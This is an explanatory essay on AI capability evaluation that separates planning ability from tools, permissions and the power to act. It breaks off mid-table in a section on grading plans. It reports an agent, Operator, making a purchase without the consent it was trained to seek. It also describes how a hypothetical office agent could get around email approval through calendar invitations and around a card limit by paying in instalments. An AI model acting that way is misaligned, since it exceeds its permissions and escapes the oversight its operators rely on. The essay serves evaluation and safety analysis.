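# Separating planning ability from the power to act in AI capability evaluations

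## Planning ability and the power to act

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists several purposes for these tests, including comparing systems, tracking progress and estimating whether a system could contribute to serious harm. The word "can" covers both the ability to work out how to reach a goal and the means to carry out the steps, and a system that has one may lack the other.

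Planning ability is how well a system can work out a sequence of steps that would achieve a goal, whether or not it can carry them out. Affordances are the tools, permissions, access, resources and contacts through which a system can affect the world. The power to act is what a system can change, given its abilities and affordances. It therefore depends partly on planning ability. For example, a system with a bank account can make little use of the account if it cannot work out whom to pay.

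### One model in three settings

Suppose a company asks a language model to organise a two-day meeting for fifty people. A language model, or model, is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training.

With text only, the model can draw up a plan to settle the dates, shortlist hotels, ask for quotations, pay a deposit and send the invitations. An employee has to carry out every step, and may find that one of the hotels closed last year. With a web browser, the same model can check prices, discover that the best hotel is full and revise the plan. It can also submit an enquiry form, which already has a small effect outside the conversation. With a bank account as well, it can pay the deposit, which commits the company's money.

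Giving a model access to tools such as a browser leaves its weights and its skill at ordering steps and foreseeing obstacles unchanged, but it increases the number of steps the model can complete without a person, and so the harm a mistake can do. A browser also improves the plan itself, because the model can work from current facts. This effect is harder to classify, and an evaluator who compares only the finished plans is comparing a mixture of skill and access.

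Companies now offer products that let AI agents spend and move money. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026), published in September, describes a business account from Ant International that lets AI agents move money under set permissions. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026), published in November, describes a Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for the user.

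A model on its own only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, to browse or make payments. A tool is a function that the scaffold makes available, such as a search engine or a payment service. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), tools supply functions that the model cannot perform internally, a controller governs how the system executes and checks proposed actions, memory carries information from one interaction to the next, and credentials determine which operations the system can perform. For example, read-only access to a database prevents the system from changing the records directly,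 although its output may still influence a person who can change them.

A system may also have a tool that it does not have permission to use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates affordances from permissions and describes a case in which an agent had the first without the second. A user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but Operator bought it without asking, even though OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible steps. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concludes that control belongs at the point where an action takes effect, since an agent with the role of research analyst may still be able to construct a purchase order. A permission enforced by software belongs among a system's affordances because it limits what the system can change, whereas an instruction does not remove the affordance.

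### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provides the most developed vocabulary for these differences. It defines a system's available affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it. The psychologist J. J. Gibson had earlier used the term, before the field of AI safety existed, for the ways in which things lend themselves to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the edibility of an apple and the walkability of a trail as examples.

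Sharkey and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could ever get them. A trained chatbot that is saved on a disk and not running is capable of conversation only in this sense. Contextual capabilities are what a system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that could browse the web competently but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing. Reachable capabilities also include what a system could do with affordances it could obtain for itself from its present position. In their example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator and get the sum right.

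The definitions translate easily into symbols. Write B(F) for the set of things a system could do with affordances F, F₀ for the affordances it has now, and R(F₀) for the collection of affordance sets that it could bring about by acting from F₀, with F₀ itself included. Then:

- contextual capabilities = B(F₀)
- reachable capabilities = the union of B(F) over every F in R(F₀)
- absolute capabilities = the union of B(F) over every possible F

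Therefore, contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute. Planning ability affects B(F), because a better planner does more with the same tools. It also affects R(F₀), because a better planner may find a way from its present tools to new ones.

The notation makes the line between contextual and reachable capabilities look firmer than it is. For example, a model with a browser can open a calculator page in a step or two. Whether six-digit addition is a contextual capability for that model depends on whether the evaluator takes "right now" to include a minute of browsing or only the model's next output.

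Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as orthogonal, meaning that either can increase while the other stays the same. Training a language model on a fixed body of text may greatly increase its absolute capabilities, yet throughout training the model can only predict the current batch of text. Connecting the finished model to the internet expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the need for scrutiny rises with either absolute capabilities or affordances, and they recommend audits of proposals to change a system's affordances.

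New affordances leave a system's absolute capabilities unchanged by definition, because absolute capabilities already cover what the system could do under every possible set of affordances. This definition gives an evaluator little to measure, since nobody can test a model under every set. Some sets would also provide most of the ability needed for a task. For example, a model with access to a chess engine plays excellent chess. Absolute capability is therefore much broader than planning ability, and a long list of things a system could do with the right equipment shows little about how well it plans.

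The independence also assumes an agreed boundary between the system and its surroundings. Sharkey and colleagues define the system as the model together with its standing prompts and any database from which it retrieves text. Adding a manual for offensive hacking software to the prompt can therefore give the system capabilities that the bare model lacks. But their framework lists scaffolding both as a parameter of the system and as a factor that determines its affordances, so an evaluator who improves a scaffold could describe the result as a change in either the system or its affordances.

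Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model much more narrowly, as the function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a score to each possible next token. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the procedure that splits text into tokens and the one that picks the next token from the scores. They regard this choice of boundary as largely conventional and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may as well count as part of it. By this rule, a model combined with a complicated scaffold that never varies counts as a new model.

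### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers have long drawn a version of this distinction, between general and specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player at the service line with racquet and ball in hand has the specific ability to serve, but miles from any court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) traces the idea to J. L. Austin, who noticed that "he can" sometimes refers to an ability, sometimes to an opportunity, and sometimes to both.

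Austin's three uses of "can" fit AI systems well. In "the model can plan a fraud," the word refers to an ability, while in "the model can send email," it may refer only to an opportunity. Contextual capability, as Sharkey and colleagues use the term, is Austin's combined use, which requires both the skill and the means.

Kittle argues that general abilities are always relative to some set of circumstances, even when nobody mentions them. A person who claims to play tennis normally means on a proper court in decent weather, and makes no claim about sandstorms. Kittle also imagines several people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only under certain conditions. Marvin can do it only while listening to one particular song, and Margot can do it while listening to any music. None of them can do it in a silent room, yet they all still have the general ability, and we can describe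 how their abilities differ only by stating the circumstances in which each would succeed. Similarly, the claim that a model can plan is incomplete until the evaluator states how much time the model has, whether it can take notes, and whether it starts with accurate information.

Planning ability also resembles what philosophers call knowing how. In a much-discussed example, a retired ski instructor can no longer get down a slope but can still teach others to ski. Some philosophers conclude that know-how can outlast ability. Others reply that the instructor still has the ability in a looser sense, because he would succeed in some other circumstances. A text-only model that writes a sound plan for someone else to follow is in a similar position. The comparison with the pianist is weaker in one respect, because planning skill can sometimes help a model get the tools it lacks, while skill at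 the keyboard doesn't help a pianist get a piano.

Harding and Sharadin turn the philosophical work on abilities into a test for models. Roughly, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions in which it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Their scare quotes mark a thin sense of the word, in which a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. An evaluator can check this by changing the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that answers 57 because the user told it to give that answer to every question fails the check, even though 57 is correct.

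This account explains why a model that fails in one setting may still have the ability. It may fail because the prompt is clumsy, or because a content filter blocks every answer of a certain kind. Harding and Sharadin say that a perfect filter only masks the ability, so the model still has it even though the model and filter together do not. Similarly, a missing tool can hide planning ability if the test scores only completed tasks. Successes need equal care, since a model may have memorised the answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, state the general principle that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, and that anyone who draws this inference already relies on some theory of what capability is.

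### Other ways of dividing the subject

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names three pillars of agency: intelligence (knowledge and the capacity to reason with it), affordances (the extent of a system's possible actions) and goal-directedness (a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others). Planning falls under intelligence, since the paper treats it as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed best. The power to act falls mainly under affordances. The paper illustrates the gap with a person who has locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but is described as having no affordances.

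Goal-directedness concerns what a system would pursue, so it is separate from both planning ability and the power to act. A test of planning ability usually supplies the goal. Bengio and colleagues include goal-directedness because they are asking what makes a system dangerous. They argue that a system needs all three pillars to pose the risks they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it.

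Their discussion also shows how hard it is to remove all of a system's affordances. A system confined to an isolated computer still has some, because people read what it writes and may act on it. A system that only answers questions becomes part of an agent once someone repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next, has other software carry out the answers, and tells it what happened. The text-only model in the company meeting example therefore also has affordances, through the employee.

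In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the capacity to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity is how intricate a goal the system can form or pursue, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Efficacy is the closest of the four to the power to act. It depends on how much the system can change within its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reachable only through human intermediaries, or physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate this by comparing an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars.

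Goal complexity measures the kind of goal a system can handle, not how good its plans are. The higher levels do involve planning, since a system must break a goal into subgoals and balance and sequence them. But AlphaGo receives level 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 receives level 3, even though AlphaGo is superhuman at Go.

The profiles also show how easily the effects of planning ability and tools get mixed up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5, without tools, at level 2 for efficacy. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, at level 3 for efficacy and level 4 for goal complexity. The two profiles differ in both model and tools, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the gain in goal complexity to stronger reasoning. They also observe that access to outside knowledge can itself raise goal complexity, and that the same underlying model may have very different profiles depending on its environment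 and tools. Their levels are useful for describing a deployed system, but they don't show how much of a difference between two systems comes from the model.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, propose generality, capability and control, where control means the agent's own control and not human control over AI. They plot an agent's rate of success against the difficulty of the task. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is its steepness, because an agent whose success falls off sharply at some difficulty has left few gaps among the easier tasks. For an agent π in an environment μ, they define control as

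c(π, μ) = H_max − H(μ, π)

where H measures how widely spread the agent's visited states are likely to be and H_max is the largest possible spread. They average this over the environments in which the agent is likely to succeed. In their example, a grid containing a goal and some pits, an agent that heads straight for the goal has high control and one that wanders at random has very little.

That formula measures how deliberately an agent behaves. In their discussion, Burden and Hernández-Orallo also use "control" to mean an agent's hold over its environment, and only this wider sense is close to the power to act. The scheme does not measure planning ability separately. Planning ability contributes both to capability, along with what the agent can see and do, and to deliberate behaviour.

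Burden and Hernández-Orallo say that the three factors are "not entirely orthogonal". Greater hold over the environment opens up new affordances, which can raise capability, and a more capable agent may find weaknesses in its environment that increase its hold. Sharkey and colleagues mostly use "capability" for something different, so the orthogonality they describe may not contradict this. Burden and Hernández-Orallo mean success in the environments that the agent actually faces, which a new tool can improve, whereas Sharkey and colleagues' absolute capability already takes every tool into account.

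### Two questions about measurement

Usage also varies in other papers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can execute with its tools, and "affordances" for its components and design. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* counts tools and credentials as part of technical capability. A claim that a system has a capability may therefore describe the model, the tools and access it is given, or both, and readers have to find out which before comparing results.

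To measure planning ability separately from the power to act, evaluators would need tests that vary one while holding the other fixed. This is difficult because even a text-only model can act through the people who read its output, and giving a model a browser improves its plans as well as its ability to carry them out. Evaluators can also count a scaffold as either part of the system or part of its surroundings.

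Whether evaluators should measure planning ability separately from the power to act depends on how they will use the result. A score for planning alone remains informative when a developer adds a tool, but it does not show what the system can do today. A score for the whole system does show that, but it goes out of date when the system's access changes. If a system that plans well can also obtain tools that nobody gave it, a test limited to its current tools may understate what it can already do.

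## Sorting tools into aids to thinking and means of acting

To measure a model's planning ability separately from its power to act, an evaluator must decide which tools the model may keep during the test. Many tools fall between a notepad, which seems harmless, and a bank account, which does not. A common starting point is to distinguish information-gathering actions, which leave the world unchanged, from world-changing actions.

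### Moves that help a player think

An influential version of this distinction comes from *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994), which recorded the keystrokes of people playing Tetris. In the game, shapes fall one at a time, and the player rotates them and moves them sideways to fill complete rows. The standard theory was that a player identifies the shape, works out where it should go, and only then presses any keys. If so, a shape with four orientations should need 1.5 rotations on average, since it appears in a random orientation and is equally likely to end up in any of the four. Players rotated shapes more often than this, and sometimes began within a tenth of a second of a shape appearing, before all of it was on the screen.

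Kirsh and Maglio argue that the extra rotations help players think. They reject the explanation that players hastily acted on a first guess and corrected it later, because a wrong guess takes time to undo, yet even experts made the extra rotations regularly. Rotating a shape that is still entering the screen reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner, and players did this more often when the visible part could belong to several shapes. Turning a shape with a key may also save the effort of imagining it turned. Using the key takes as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimate that imagining the turn takes 800 to 1,200, although that estimate rests on a pilot test with three players. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that people undid a larger share of their moves as they got better at the game.

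Kirsh and Maglio call these moves epistemic actions, and they call moves that bring the player physically closer to the goal pragmatic actions. They define the two by an action's main purpose, and an epistemic action is still a physical action that moves something. An evaluator worried about harm cares more about effects, and sorting by effect can give a different answer. A burglar who opens a safe only to see what is inside has acted for information, but the safe is now open. Kirsh and Maglio also concede that one rotation can serve both purposes, which makes its purpose hard to establish even from a complete record of keystrokes. The purposes of an AI system are at least as hard to establish, so effects give evaluators a firmer basis for sorting its tools.

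Many AI planning programs search for a path through possible states of the world, from the present state to the goal. For such a program, moving a shape left and then back again is a waste of time, because it leaves the world unchanged. Based on their study, Kirsh and Maglio propose that each state in the search should record what the agent knows as well as the physical state of the world.

A simple notation shows the effect of this change. Write a state as (w, b), where w is the actual state of the world and b is the set of states that the agent considers possible. Then:

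- an information-gathering action that returns an observation o turns (w, b) into (w, b′), where b′ keeps only the members of b that are consistent with o
- a world-changing action with the predictable effect f turns (w, b) into (f(w), b′), where b′ contains f(v) for every v in b

Suppose an agent must book a meeting room and knows that exactly one of two rooms is free, but not which. At the start, b has two members, one for each room that could be free. Checking the room calendar removes one of them without changing w, and booking the free room then changes w. A planner that tracks only w would have no reason to check the calendar first.

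### Five hard cases

Real tools rarely fit a single category. A scratchpad, where a model writes intermediate notes, is close to a pure aid to thinking if the scaffold deletes the notes when the task ends. If the scaffold keeps the notes, they carry information into later tasks, and if other agents can read them, the scratchpad is also a way to send messages.

A calculator that runs on the same machine as the agent affects the world even less, since it only returns the answer to a sum. One that runs on somebody else's website also gives the site's owner the numbers, which may be sensitive, such as salaries.

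Evaluators can sensibly ignore the traces a web search leaves on a server if nobody will act on them, since counting every trace as a change to the world would make all online research a form of action. The wording of the query matters more, because a search that names the target of a secret takeover reveals that target to the search company. Opening some web addresses also triggers an operation, such as confirming a subscription, so an agent that only follows links may act even if it has no tool meant for acting.

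A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, can multiply two numbers or delete a folder. Whether it counts as an aid to thinking or a means of acting depends on which files it can access and whether it has a network connection.

A message to a person is the hardest case to classify. An agent may email a hotel only to find out whether it has a room, but the hotel may then hold the room, or a clerk may mention the event to a journalist. The agent controls neither effect directly, and an evaluator can't make the clerk forget the message afterwards.

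These cases suggest that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether it is an aid to thinking or a means of acting. At a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, about 140 experts identified several ways to classify agent tools, including by the actions they make possible, by how critical they are, and by whether they can reach outside resources or write to them. Sorting by access suits the code interpreter best, because it separates an interpreter that can change company files from one that can't.

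### When a tool is part of thinking

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) used the Tetris findings in an argument that makes it harder to divide tools neatly into these two groups. They claim that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does what we would readily call thinking inside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They don't extend this to every handy object. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking.

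A scratchpad that a model always has and relies on seems to meet similar conditions. If Clark and Chalmers are right, an evaluator who removes it before a planning test is testing a different system with less memory, rather than uncovering the model's true ability. A search engine fits less well, since most of what it returns is new to the model and some of it may be unreliable.

Evaluators can reply that, wherever a mind ends, they only need a boundary that two evaluators would draw in the same place and that keeps a planning test from affecting anyone outside it. One workable rule is to count a tool as an aid to thinking if the evaluator can erase everything the tool did once the test is over. This rule allows a temporary scratchpad, a local calculator, a search over a saved collection of pages, and a code interpreter on a disposable machine without a network connection. It excludes live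 web searches and messages to real people.

This rule is compatible with the extended-mind argument, because a tool can be both part of thinking and a means of acting. If Otto's notebook contains his bank password, the notebook may be part of his memory and also give him access to his account. But the rule doesn't show how much an aid contributes to a plan, so a planning score means little unless the evaluator lists the aids the model had.

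### Which tools agents have

The largest attempt to sort tools in this way is *How are AI agents used?* (2026) by Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Stein examined tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Developers publish MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools to agents. Stein collected 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found 177,436 tools on them.

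The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, and action tools directly change something outside the agent. Human experts who independently classified samples agreed with its grouping 81% of the time.

Stein's scheme settles the hard cases by fixed rules. Scratchpads and calculators count as reasoning, and internet search counts as perception. Sending messages and running code count as action, even if the code runs in a sealed-off environment. An agent that averages a column of figures with a statistics tool is therefore using a reasoning tool, but if it computes the same average by running a line of Python, it is using an action tool.

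Action tools made up 36% of the published tools but about 65% of downloads over the whole period. Their share of monthly downloads, which Stein treats as a stand-in for use, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the growth mainly to general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

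The growth is large, but download counts are weak evidence of what agents do:

- Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures.
- A download records that somebody installed a server, not that an agent used it. The figures also leave out tools that run remotely and the ready-made connections inside chatbots.
- The calculation treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each installation adds nine uses to the action side, even if its owner only ever reads.
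- A few servers dominate. On one of the two download sites that Stein used, the top 1% of servers account for 79% of downloads, so a handful of wrong labels could move the result.
- The sample leans towards software developers. Servers mainly for software and IT work account for 90% of its downloads, compared with about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a registry that counts use more directly.

An agent may use a browser tool only to read pages, but the tool still counts as an action tool because it can also click and type. Part of the rise therefore reflects the spread of tools that can both read and act, and Stein acknowledges that the method can't meaningfully track what agents do with them. The safest reading is that developers are increasingly installing tools that would let an agent change things, though how often agents use them that way is unknown.

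Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped build the servers, such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes. The share of new servers with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share may well be higher, since text copied from a chatbot leaves no mark in that record. AI help with coding is a smaller step than an agent writing new tools for itself, because a person may still have chosen what to build. But the supply of tools now depends less on how much code people can write.

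### Assessing the acting side without running the model

An evaluator can read a system's code to learn a good deal about what the system could change. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers read the code and scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes. Two attributes concern impact (the actions the system can take and the environment it acts in), and three concern oversight (how the agents' interactions are organised, when the system consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing).

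Many of the scores depend on settings. One setting allows code execution, and an application got the high score for actions unless its developer had explicitly turned it off. Another controls whether code runs inside a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer. AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default, so an agent can still act outside the machine. A third setting determines whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only when it is about to finish, or never.

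Eight of the ten applications scored high for actions, and seven scored high for environment. The three raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was highest for how the agents' interactions are organised (0.67) and lowest for actions (0.30), which is discouraging because actions are the attribute closest to the power to act. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do.

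Code inspection requires few resources, and it can't cause an accident because nobody runs the agent. For the same reason, it misses behaviour that appears only in use, including how the agent responds to its users. It may also miss limits set outside the code. For example, a payment tool looks the same in the scaffold whether the bank caps transfers at £50 or £50,000.

An inventory of tools and permissions fills some of these gaps. For a hypothetical office agent that arranges meetings for a small company, the evaluator would list each tool, what the agent may do with it, and what it could change outside the agent's workspace.

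| Tool | What the agent may do | Possible effects outside its workspace | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Read and write; the scaffold deletes it after each task | None | Aid to thinking |
| Local calculator | Do sums | None | Aid to thinking |
| Web search | Send queries and read results | The search company learns the query | Aid to thinking if the pages are a saved copy |
| Staff calendar | Read entries, create events and invite anyone | Changes people's schedules and sends invitations | Both |
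| Code interpreter | Run programs offline, with access to the shared drive | Changes or deletes company files | Both |
| Email | Write drafts that an employee must send | Reaches anyone, after approval | Means of acting |
| Company card | Pay up to £500 at a time without approval | Spends money | Means of acting |

The calendar emails an invitation to each guest, so the agent can send unchecked text to any address by putting it in an event's description, although the company probably believes that an employee checks every message the agent sends. The agent can also get around the card limit if a hotel accepts instalments, for example by paying a £2,000 deposit in four parts. Neither gap is visible in a single row, so the evaluator finds them only by asking what the tools can do together.

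The evaluator can also use the inventory to set up a planning test for this agent. They can leave the notes file and calculator in place, supply saved web pages and a copy of the calendar, disconnect the interpreter from the shared drive, and remove email and the card. The agent can then still look up information and work through problems, but it can't commit the company to anything.

The inventory describes F₀, the affordances the system has now. It doesn't show how well the model would use them, so it can't show whether this model would notice the gap in the calendar. A password saved on the shared drive would also give the system powers that the inventory doesn't list.

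### What autonomy measures

The inventory records which steps a person has to approve. Many researchers would call this a fact about the agent's autonomy, but others use "autonomy" to mean something closer to skill. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. This definition leaves open whether the capacity comes from permission or from competence.

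*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. Its five levels describe the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent at level 4, and an observer who can watch the agent or switch it off at level 5. In the paper's example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

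Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the most complex task that an agent can complete from start to finish with acceptable reliability. They measure a task's complexity, k, by the number of distinct steps in it. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the lowest success rate that the user will accept, then

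autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 84% of four-step tasks and 61% of six-step tasks. Its autonomy is 4 for a user who requires 80% success and 6 for one who accepts 60%. Wang and colleagues advise users to break a job into smaller ones if it is too complex for the agent at their chosen threshold.

An agent's rating can change under one definition without changing under the other. The office agent is roughly at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because an employee approves its emails and it does most other things alone. If the company removes that approval and every other way for staff to intervene, the agent rises to level 5, although the model is no better at arranging meetings. If the company installs a better model without changing any permissions, the agent may handle longer tasks while staying at level 4.

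Neither definition measures planning ability. Feng and colleagues' levels describe how the developer has divided control between the agent and its user. Where software enforces that division, the division is part of the agent's affordances. Wang and colleagues' measure counts only finished tasks, so it rises with better tools as well as with greater planning ability.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy also blurs their own distinction. They criticise code inspection for missing how agents and users interact, and suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help at first, then adding help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. An agent that stops to ask permission would get a low level, as its design suggests it should, but so would an agent that has complete freedom and keeps making mistakes. A better model could also raise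 an agent's level without any change to its design.

Stein's division avoids much of this confusion. In it, an agent's range of possible actions depends on its tools, its autonomy on how developers have configured it, and its ability to pursue complicated goals on the underlying model and its memory. An evaluator can learn much about the agent's possible actions and autonomy from a list of its tools and the scaffold's code, but has to run the model to learn how well it plans.

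## Grading a plan before it is carried out

The most direct way to measure planning ability is to ask a model for a plan and grade the plan without executing it. The model needs no working tools, so the test can't harm anyone, and a slow website can't lower a good plan's grade. The evaluator still needs a way to tell whether the plan would have worked. If the task has exact rules, a short program can check the plan. For everyday tasks, such as organising a meeting, evaluators often use another language model to judge it.

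### Tasks with exact rules

Automated planning is a branch of AI much older than language models. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of tests that applies its methods to language models, use its simplest kind of task, which has five parts:

- states, each of which is the set of facts that are true at one moment
- actions, where each action a has preconditions pre(a) (facts that must already be true), additions add(a) (facts it makes true) and deletions del(a) (facts it makes false)
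- a transition function γ, which gives the next state: γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a) if s contains every fact in pre(a), and is undefined otherwise
- an initial state s₀
- a goal G, which is a set of facts, so that any state containing all of them is a goal state

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It is valid if each action is possible in the state before it, meaning that sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) is defined for every i, and if the final state sₙ contains every fact in the goal G.

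In Blocksworld, one of the two domains in PlanBench, a single hand stacks coloured blocks. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Suppose a blue block sits on an orange block, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. A plan that sounds sensible is to take the blue block off, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one.

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
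|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | Blue is on orange, orange is on the table, blue is clear, the hand is empty |
| Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange, blue is clear, the hand is empty | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, the hand is holding blue |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, the hand is empty | Undefined, because the hand is not empty |

The plan still needs a step that puts the blue block on the table before the hand can pick up the orange one. A reader could easily miss this, because anyone following the instructions would put the blue block down without thinking.

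A program can catch an invalid step in a plan before the plan is carried out. Evaluators write the task's rules in a standard language called PDDL, and a checker such as VAL tests the plan against them one action at a time. The checker accepts any valid plan because it doesn't compare the plan with a model answer. In one PlanBench example, GPT-4's plan passed even though it moved a red block unnecessarily and took six steps when four would have been enough.

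This method cleanly separates planning ability from the power to act. The models have no tools, and the rules give them all the same imaginary actions, so differences in their scores can't come from differences in the actions available to them.

### From PlanBench to later models

Early results were poor. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems, and an older model, InstructGPT-3, for 6.8%. GPT-4 also struggled with a simpler part of planning. Given a starting state and a list of actions, it correctly predicted the resulting state in only 31.8% of cases.

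Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether models rely on the stated rules or on training text about real blocks and trucks. They disguised the problems by replacing the names of objects, facts and actions with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program does equally well on the original and disguised versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran this kind of test on much harder problems. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, gave each model one attempt without tools, and checked every plan with VAL. For comparison, they ran three conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of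 the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best conventional planner on the standard problems and almost matched it on the disguised ones. Newer models have come out since, so the best models would probably score higher now.

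Familiarity with the puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini's result. Its visible reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles in its training data. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains when they were disguised, the same drop as in the other four.

Names can strongly affect other models' scores. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the types of fact in Blocksworld problems while leaving the best plans unchanged. The tested language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every name changed. The model never refused to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions. A score on formal problems therefore partly reflects how easily the model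 can read the description.

These problems also leave out much of what makes everyday planning hard. Each problem gives the model the complete starting state, and every action has exactly the effect the rules describe. In the notation used earlier for information-gathering actions, b contains only the true state w, so checking a calendar would never help. A model could get a perfect score even if it would fail to look things up when it needed to.

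### Everyday tasks

Nobody has a complete list of the preconditions for booking a hotel. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, built a large planning test for tasks of this kind. Its 4,209 cases span 22 fields, and some include images or video. They fall into five groups:

- In 1,109 cases, the model sees a request and a list of tools, and writes a whole plan with a sequence of tool calls.
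- In 900 cases, it sees the record of a partly finished task, including what the tools returned, and predicts the next one, two or three actions.
- In 1,500 cases, the list includes irrelevant tools.
- In 300 cases, a tool has just failed and an equivalent one is available.
- In 400 cases, the task is impossible.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 created many of the cases by making simpler requests from existing benchmarks harder. For example, a question about the price of the beer on a restaurant table became a request for an itemised bill with tax and a service charge, split between three people. Claude also made up the tool results in these cases, and its instructions required every tool call to succeed. Two of the researchers reviewed each whole-plan case.

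Gemini 3 Pro grades each answer against a reference solution. It judges whether the answer is correct, scores it between 0 and 1, and records any of six types of error. The table shows how often GPT-5 made each type.

| Error | What goes wrong | Whole plans | Next steps |
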